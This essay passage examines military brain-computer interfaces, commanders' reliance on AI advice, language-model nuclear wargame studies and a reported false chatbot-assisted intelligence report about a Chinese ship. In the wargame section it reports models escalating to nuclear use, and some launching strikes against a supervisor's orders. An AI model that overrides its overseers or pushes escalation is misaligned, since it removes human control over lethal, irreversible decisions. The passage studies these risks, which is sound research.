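The extent of military use is harder to establish. The introduction to Gielas's post on an ICRC blog states that the United States and China are field-testing brain interfaces, but it names no system or unit. The projects with more public detail monitor people and do not fire weapons. According to Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, the US Air Force has worked with Neurable on headphones that track attention. Another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet that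 monitors helicopter pilots' mental state. Researchers have similarly monitored drone pilots, according to *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (2025). These projects don't show that anyone can safely command a weapon by thought, though armed forces may be keeping more advanced work secret.

### Koecke's case against the reactive trigger

Koecke asks whether a state could lawfully use either kind of interface to control a weapon. The Article 36 review covers "means of warfare" as well as weapons, so Koecke first has to decide how to classify the soldier. An enemy who captures the armed vehicle cannot fire it as they could a captured rifle, because the trigger is in its operator's brain. Koecke concludes that the operator is part of a weapon system and so falls under the review. However, the operator remains a combatant because he or she can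 think, refuse and switch the interface off.

Koecke finds the active interface lawful. Its operator can hesitate, look again and weigh the harm to civilians, like the operator of any other remote-controlled weapon.

The reactive interface allows none of this. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man out of uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who paused might work this out, but the reactive system could fire as soon as the soldier's brain registered an armed man. Koecke also cites a 2017 study in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare people without them. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent, depending on the set-up.

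An army might try to solve this by running soldiers through simulations, comparing their brains' responses with their later considered judgements, and approving the system if the two nearly always matched. Koecke rejects this because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues after testing, and having the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution.

Koecke also rejects the argument that the need for speed outweighs this duty. A ban would slow both sides, and an army can't justify a weapon by the pace of fighting that the weapon itself created. The soldier must therefore be able to supervise the weapon and veto a shot. The reactive interface makes this impossible, because the signal that fires the gun comes before the soldier is aware of anything to veto. Koecke concludes that reactive control of weapons is unlawful in itself.

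But the missing veto results from how engineers design the system. Although the brain responds early, they could delay the shot by a second, or use the response only to mark a possible target and wait for a deliberate command. DARPA's threat-warning programme used the response in roughly the second way, to help people notice threats. Either change would give up most of the speed but meet Koecke's objection. The finding therefore applies only to reactive interfaces that fire the weapon at once. Koecke admits that the division into active and reactive is simplified, since researchers are now combining the two.

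The claim about awareness is also open to dispute, because neuroscientists disagree about when awareness begins. Some regard a brain signal in roughly this time window as a sign of conscious recognition. Even if they are right, that would not justify the reactive trigger, because a soldier can consciously recognise an armed man without having decided to shoot him.

Koecke also claims that a soldier using the reactive interface can at best do as well as one who decides consciously. That is plausible when there is time to think, but under fire a rushed decision might be worse than a first impression, and Koecke gives no error rate for conscious operators working at the same pace. If tests showed that the reactive system made fewer mistakes, requiring conscious decisions would no longer be the obvious precaution. Koecke's argument about speed is also incomplete, because the ban would still allow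 decisions at computer speed. An army with autonomous weapons could therefore outpace one that relied on conscious soldiers.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that a weapon dangerous around civilians is unlawful everywhere. Koecke acknowledges that other lawyers would apply the duty of precaution to each attack rather than to the weapon itself. Over open water with no airliner nearby, a reactive trigger aimed at military aircraft might satisfy the law of targeting. It would still be a terrible way to decide whether to shoot at a state one is not at war with, because a pilot's brain that has learned to recognise enemy fighters will recognise them just as quickly on a peaceful patrol.

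### How much of an action the copilot supplies

Active interfaces have a different problem, which is that scalp signals are noisy. Engineers are therefore adding AI that infers what the user wants and helps to carry it out. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such a copilot on three people with no motor impairment and one who was paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). They wore a cap of sensors, and software translated their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI system used a camera to track these movements, inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

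In one task, the participants moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved his performance almost fourfold. This presumably refers to the cursor task, since he had no unaided time on the blocks to compare.

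The machine supplied enough of the skill for the paralysed man to do a task that had been impossible for him. If he wanted the block in a certain place, it hardly matters whether he or the machine steered the arm for the last few centimetres. But the experiment was small, and mistakes did no harm. His intentions were also easy to guess, because there were only a few targets and the researchers had told the participants what to do with them.

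A's commander might be wavering between firing, turning away and waiting. A copilot that completes a half-formed movement towards a block will usually help, but if it did the same with a half-formed intention to fire, it could launch a missile because of a thought the commander was about to drop.

Reactive signals may be better suited to stopping a machine than to making it fire. Gielas points out that the brain produces a measurable response when a person sees a system make a mistake. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues used such error signals to correct an interface's decoder during a six-hour experiment with ten people, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percent. In principle, a similar signal could make A's aircraft pause whenever its commander sensed that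 something was wrong. The aircraft would sometimes pause for no reason, but that would cause few problems for A in peacetime. However, Liu's experiment was about decoding and doesn't show that the same signal would reliably stop an attack.

### Machine influence on a commander's judgement

A commander decides what to order based on the information that comes in. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI that examines everything a soldier's eyes take in and warns of an enemy the soldier has not consciously noticed, so the soldier turns and fires. They compare the warning to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", except that it arrives inside the soldier's head.

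Lubell and Al-Khateeb think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question such a warning, since the system is meant to make them react faster. They also expect that soldiers may struggle to distinguish the machine's input from their own perceptions and thoughts. The soldier would be in the loop, but might only carry out the AI's commands. People normally form an intention before using a weapon to carry it out, but here the weapon could help form the intention.

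The same could happen to a commander, who would keep full legal authority while the machine's influence grew. Suppose the interface makes the radar lock vivid and a radio call from B's pilot faint, because locks predicted attacks better in its training data. This involves no deception, since both signals are real, but the interface has already determined which one stands out.

Kamienski, a professor of security studies, calls a more direct influence "cognitive autocorrect". Some interfaces can read a person's mental state and stimulate the brain to adjust it, for example when they detect anxiety. Phone autocorrect can change the meaning of a message before the writer notices, and soldiers might likewise not know how the device had changed their thinking. Kamienski doubts that these systems can implant motives, but thinks they can narrow a person's options. That could be enough to change the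 decision at the radar lock, where a calmer commander might wait out a bluff, or might take a shot that fear of starting a war would otherwise have prevented.

Other people could also use the interface to influence a commander. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine superiors who monitor their soldiers' stress and use implants to release chemicals or stimulate the brain. A general could make a commander on patrol bolder this way without issuing an order. The commander would simply feel more confident and would have no order to refuse. Mike Jackson could refuse to block the runway at Pristina because he knew he had been ordered to do it.

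Gielas suggests protecting human judgement with interfaces that only monitor the brain. If one soldier shows signs of mental overload, the system could pass the decision to another who is less stressed. This might work well for people who check images for targets. In command, however, the software would be choosing which officer decides. If a deputy is calmer because he takes the risk of war less seriously, the transfer could also determine the outcome.

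Hacking could make any of these problems worse. An enemy who corrupts an implant may have to fool only the commander, rather than everyone looking at a display in a headquarters. Afina, who studies the security of new technology, wants users to be able to override such systems unconditionally. If an AI reports incoming missiles and suggests a response, the user must be able to decide in time whether to carry it out. This rule is sensible, but it only helps commanders who can tell the system's suggestions from their own thoughts.

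### What the law makes of a soldier with an implant

Some scholars have argued that the law should treat all soldiers, enhanced or not, as weapons. Critics replied that this would reduce people to instruments, and Koecke agrees. Not every implant makes its user part of a weapon system. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think a device that only supports medical care would need no weapons review, while one that helps a soldier choose targets might.

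Implants also complicate capture and injury. IHL protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too wounded to fight, but a soldier can't put down an implant as they would a rifle. It may keep transmitting what its owner sees and hears, and in theory the owner could use it to call in a strike while pretending to surrender. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that armies will stop accepting surrender from anyone they suspect of having an implant. They suggest that soldiers declare the device, show that it is off and let the other side check that it isn't transmitting. The check will be hard to arrange because neither army will want to reveal how its equipment works.

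Implants could also change what counts as escalation. If B jams the data link to A's aircraft today, A will probably only protest. But Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that disrupting an implant might cause brain damage. If B's jamming injured A's commander, A could treat it as an attack on its personnel. B might have escalated the conflict without knowing that the commander had an implant.

Gielas reports that some have considered a complete ban on military brain interfaces disproportionate because it could hold back treatments for patients. States could instead ban only interfaces that control weapons directly, much as they banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995 without banning other military lasers. Such a rule would prohibit Koecke's reactive trigger, but not an implant that only advises a commander or changes his or her mood. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap.

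### When machines direct people

Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to work the other way round, with machines in charge of people. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They argue that the officer who chooses targets is easier to replace than the soldier who loads the gun, because AI has advanced faster at analysis and planning than robots have at crossing mud or handling objects. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. AI has become much better at planning since they wrote, which strengthens that part of their case.

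Soldiers could come to obey a machine without being ordered to. The US Army has sought an AI assistant for its infantry headset that would detect targets and predict what the enemy will do. If the assistant is usually right and draws on many sensors, a soldier who ignores it puts others at risk, so its advice could gradually acquire what Sparrow and Henschke call the "force of orders". They suspect that Scharre's rocket-defence gun is already a minotaur because automation bias makes its operator unlikely to contradict it.

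Sparrow and Henschke take the moral case for minotaurs seriously because such teams may win battles and save the lives of their own soldiers. They sense that it is wrong for a machine to send people to their deaths, but find it hard to explain why without also condemning human generals, who risk soldiers' lives for larger purposes. They also concede that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. If an AI commanded an army, civilian leaders would presumably still set the army's aims, so one could call the whole arrangement a centaur.

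That is little comfort on a peacetime patrol, where a single engagement can create a crisis that civilian leaders did not choose. Sparrow and Henschke's argument is also strongest where success is clearly defined. They note that AI tends to excel at wargames, which have rules and a score. There is no agreed way to score whether a patch of sea is worth the risk of war, so A's commander has less reason to defer to a machine on that question than on where to aim.

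### The radar lock with an implanted commander

Suppose A gives its commander an implant that reads only deliberate commands. The commander looks at the same screen and imagines one movement to fire, another to turn away and a third to hold course. The aircraft might respond a fraction of a second sooner than it would to a keyboard, but this makes little difference because the commander spends most of the available time trying to work out what B's pilot intends. The choice is as much the commander's as it was without the implant.

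With a reactive trigger, the lock appears on the screen, the commander's brain recognises a threat, and the aircraft launches a missile within about half a second. A has formally left the decision to the commander, and the signal that triggers the launch comes from the commander's brain. But the commander has made no decision and may have been about to order the aircraft to turn away.

A two-way implant is harder to judge. The decision-support system estimates that B is probably attacking. The commander experiences this estimate as sudden certainty and deliberately orders the aircraft to fire. The order would pass Koecke's test, because it was conscious and the commander could have withheld it. But the commander could not tell that the reason for it came from software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what the system can do, detects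 this failure better than the distinction between active and reactive. For a decision that could start a war, the implant's influence on the commander's judgment matters more than how it transmits the order.

A would need several safeguards to ensure that the choice is the commander's own. The machine's assessment should appear on a screen that other officers can see, so that everyone knows it came from the machine. Nobody should be able to stimulate the commander's brain while a decision is pending, even to reduce stress. Firing should require a deliberate command and a separate confirmation, with enough time between them for the commander to reconsider. If the decoder's confidence is low, the aircraft should hold fire. A copilot could complete a turn away but not a shot. The commander should also be able to switch off the implant and still control the aircraft with ordinary controls.

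A could test these arrangements in exercises where commanders judge the same recorded encounters with and without the implant, and where some of the machine's assessments are deliberately wrong. If a commander's decisions changed whenever the assessment did, regardless of the other evidence, the machine would effectively be making them.

The safeguards would use up most of the time the implant was supposed to save. Reading a screen and confirming an order can take several seconds, so the commander would be much slower than an autonomous aircraft and hardly faster than an officer with a keyboard. If A wants a human decision, it would gain more by ordering its uncrewed fighter to turn away from a lock, which could give the commander minutes to think and call the government.

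## Do AI advisers escalate more than people?

If A's aircraft turns away from the radar lock, its commander and government gain a few minutes, in which they might ask a language model what to do next. People would still have the authority to decide, but if such models recommend force more readily than human advisers do, their advice could make war more likely.

Nobody knows yet whether AI advisers escalate more than people. In several experiments since 2024, language models have escalated quickly, sometimes to nuclear strikes. But few of those experiments compared the models with people, and the results depend heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the question. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the best-known experiment, points out in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile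 silos, but is concerned that armed forces already use such systems to advise human strategists.

### How a language-model wargame works

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders and respond to an invented crisis. When a language model plays, a program sends it a description of the country it leads, including the country's history and aims, and a summary of events so far. The model picks from a list of actions and usually writes down its reasons. Once every country has moved, the program works out the results, updates the summary and starts the next turn.

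*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early game of this kind. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models in games that began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

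All five models escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but a single model without it is weak evidence.

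Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. But those models could launch strikes themselves, whereas an adviser can only recommend them.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a surprise attack.

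On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number but showed the models only the descriptions.

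The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three upper levels. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's cities.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

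The first column slightly overstates nuclear use. Threats to destroy cities rank above tactical strikes on Payne's ladder, so a model that made such a threat counts as having passed the level of tactical use even if it never used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used one.

The 95 percent in many headlines about AI using nuclear weapons is the share of games in which at least one side used them at the tactical level or above. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats. Payne's paper gives 95 percent both for games in which the two sides each signalled a willingness to use nuclear weapons and for games with tactical use. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond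 nuclear signalling.

### Choices and accidents

The last column of the table includes both choices and accidents. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5 to 15 percent, depending on how high the model had judged the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

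Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars happened this way. In one, it had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it held back for most of the game and then, near the deadline, ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program turned these into an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen to use nuclear weapons, though not to destroy cities, in a game where accidents were common.

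Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a surprise attack. The briefing for that scenario said that the opponent might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so Gemini's choice, though extreme, was close to what the briefing recommended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticizes the game more broadly for linking aggression to winning, and says that it still produced few attacks on cities.

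That complaint is fair, because a side gained territory whenever it chose a more forceful action than its opponent, and it gained more when the difference was larger. The rules also discounted strategic threats until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models could see who was winning, though not the numbers.

In Payne's study, no model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender and included proposing a ceasefire. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", since the models did not make even small concessions when they were losing. It is less surprising given that they would have lost territory by conceding. The models did return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, about 7 percent of all choices. Payne counts this as the status quo, but diplomats in a real crisis would welcome it.

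### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, it passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it passed that level every time and won 75 percent. Payne thinks the model's training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

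A system that seemed cautious in ordinary testing might therefore recommend very different action when an officer tells it that only a few minutes remain. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. In two of the four, the players were told that their survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the race for minerals, where the stakes were lower, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

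Because whoever held more territory on the last turn won, the deadline also let a player launch a nuclear strike on that turn without facing the aftermath that a government would always have to deal with.

### Predicting the other side

A's commander may need a forecast more than a recommendation, because the hard part is judging what B's pilot intends. Payne counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on the ladder. By that standard, Claude's predictions were accurate 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent.

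The standard is very loose at the bottom of the ladder, where a formal diplomatic protest scores 3 and a limited border incursion scores 50. A model that predicted a protest would count as accurate even if an incursion followed. An encounter between two aircraft belongs in that part of the ladder, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could interpret a radar lock.

The models also made serious mistakes when an opponent changed its behaviour. After GPT-5.2 had made threats and then held back, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the turn that GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. Gemini's reasoning had included the possibility that the empty threats were hiding a real attack, but its forecast did not account for it. Human intelligence analysts have made the same mistake, so this example does not show that people would have done better.

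### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models and how companies train them. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie, specialists in nuclear strategy and wargaming, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents learns mostly from the exaggerated statements.

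League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the escalation comes from the design of the war games. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

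The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the explanations. Still, their result is a useful warning. If A's officials tell a system to "protect A's claim to these waters", they give it an objective much like the one that preceded nuclear use in the third game. An instruction to protect the claim without starting a war would describe what A wants more accurately.

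### A nuclear benchmark with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single questions, which is closer to how an official might consult an adviser. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country was deciding and, in some versions, added that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. They asked each of eight models all 9,514 resulting questions five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

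In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers chose a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Using nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced different advice. Some of the disagreement comes from the study's method, which used a fairly high randomness setting and reshuffled the options each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on escalation, also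 chose nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences about danger did. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real policy, since states differ in how early they threaten to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias, but it could still mislead A's commander. A model that predicts more aggression from one country than another in identical circumstances may interpret the same radar lock differently depending on whose aircraft it is.

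Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so they cannot say whether experts would have made fewer threats. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that it opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

### Asking in Japanese

Even the language of a question can change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game and left civilians and morality out of the instructions.

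When its side was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 percent of the runs in English but never in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in the same situation fell from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese. In an evenly balanced game, Claude's rate fell from 93 percent in English to 17 percent in Japanese. In the Japanese runs, Claude often brought up moral costs and the loss of life, which the instructions had left out.

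The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered most. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet English instructions for the unnecessary strike and told it to do all its analysis in a particular language. The model launched the strike 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The order to reason in English more than doubled the original rate of 40 percent, although it had nothing to do with war.

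Asking questions in another language would not make an army's AI advisers peaceful. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched an unnecessary strike in most runs, whatever the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched it in every French and Portuguese run, but far less often in English. Allies who asked the same model the same question in their own languages could therefore get opposite advice.

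GPT-5.2 took part in several of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Tactical level passed in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power for 12 to 20 turns | Tactical level passed in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
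| Touchent | Advise on the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. But the range is too wide for this difference to explain all of it. The same model can appear very peaceful or very aggressive depending on the test, so these figures can't be used to predict what it would advise about a radar lock.

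### The few comparisons with people

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent quotes the paper's weaker original wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario.

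A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), does not show that models are generally more aggressive than people. It used four exercises that instructors had run with graduate students at American universities. Three were about international tensions over Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire. Each group of students represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same briefings and options.

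The models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would agree. The models did not agree much among themselves either, and including the students' choices lowered the overall agreement only slightly.

Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude escalated the most, the students less, and GPT-5.2 stayed fairly steady. The models usually justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, even as the choices became harsher, so a commander can't rely on calm language as a sign of cautious advice.

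The students were not ministers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone, which is a problem with all wargames. League and Dawson note that human players also tend to take more action in games than they would in reality, so a model that matched them might still be too aggressive for a real crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a game about Greenland with the record of territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Those disputes had real stakes, but the leaders did not choose from a list of eight actions, so researchers have to decide which action each event most resembles.

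Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use such games to forecast wars, but they can still help a government choose an AI adviser, because it needs to know how the model behaves. However, the evidence soon becomes outdated. Companies have released newer models since most of these tests, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they examined. They also warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model it is built on.

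### Making a model less escalatory

Because models are so sensitive to their instructions, users can also make them more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent.

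They then restored the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions, which were about 1,800 words long. When they asked the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, the score fell by 57 percent and nuclear attacks stopped. Asking it to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28 percent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

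Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the escalation in such games is easy to remove, but it involved one small model and ten runs of each version. Countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, though more slowly. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's games without deadlines show the danger, since its opponents learned that they could pressure it into backing down. No escalation score can identify the adviser A wants, which is one that avoids war without giving up the disputed sea at the first radar lock.

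If 50 words of instructions can halve a model's escalation score, other instructions of the same length might double it. Whoever writes the instructions for A's decision-support system therefore influences every recommendation the commander receives, and that person could be a contractor who knows nothing about the disputed sea. A's ministers already approve the rules of engagement, and they should approve these instructions too.

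## Does the person who approves really decide?

Even if A's ministers word the instructions for their decision-support system carefully, it will sometimes give bad advice, and they are counting on the commander to notice. A commander who approves a recommendation has legally made the decision, but in practice the approval decides something only if the commander would have refused a bad recommendation. To do that, the commander must be able to recognise a bad recommendation and be free to refuse it.

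People can misjudge a machine's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias can make them act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice they have good reason to trust. Either could lead a commander to fire needlessly at B's pilot, whether because the screen shows a high probability of attack or despite a correct reading that B's aircraft has begun to turn away.

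More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked five hundred recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one carefully.

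### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from features such as the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which some features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

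After most answers, the participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. It came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least background changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a little more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding.

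The curve shows who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly show who relies on it too much, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had also been to university, and this time they separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check it, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. These figures understate the danger because the advice in many of those rounds was correct. When it was wrong,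 cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. This figure is probably too high.

Participants counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The cadets' analysis covers 516 rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

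The cadets' advantage over the public looks more solid. They knew more about AI and got 77 percent of practice answers right, against the public's 52 percent, but the advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is sensible. Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't show that it does.

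Cadets are students, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and want others to repeat it with mid-career and senior officers. The task also made independent judgment easier than many real approvals do, because participants saw the evidence and committed to an answer before receiving any advice. An officer who receives a finished intelligence report has usually done neither.

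### The Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that a chatbot had helped to produce it.

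The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's reporting.

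According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military then moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and found that it had the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding.

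CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official thought the type of chatbot made little difference, saying the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear which checks the report had passed and whether the analyst knew about the mistake. Nobody has explained publicly what made officials look again. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single anonymous source.

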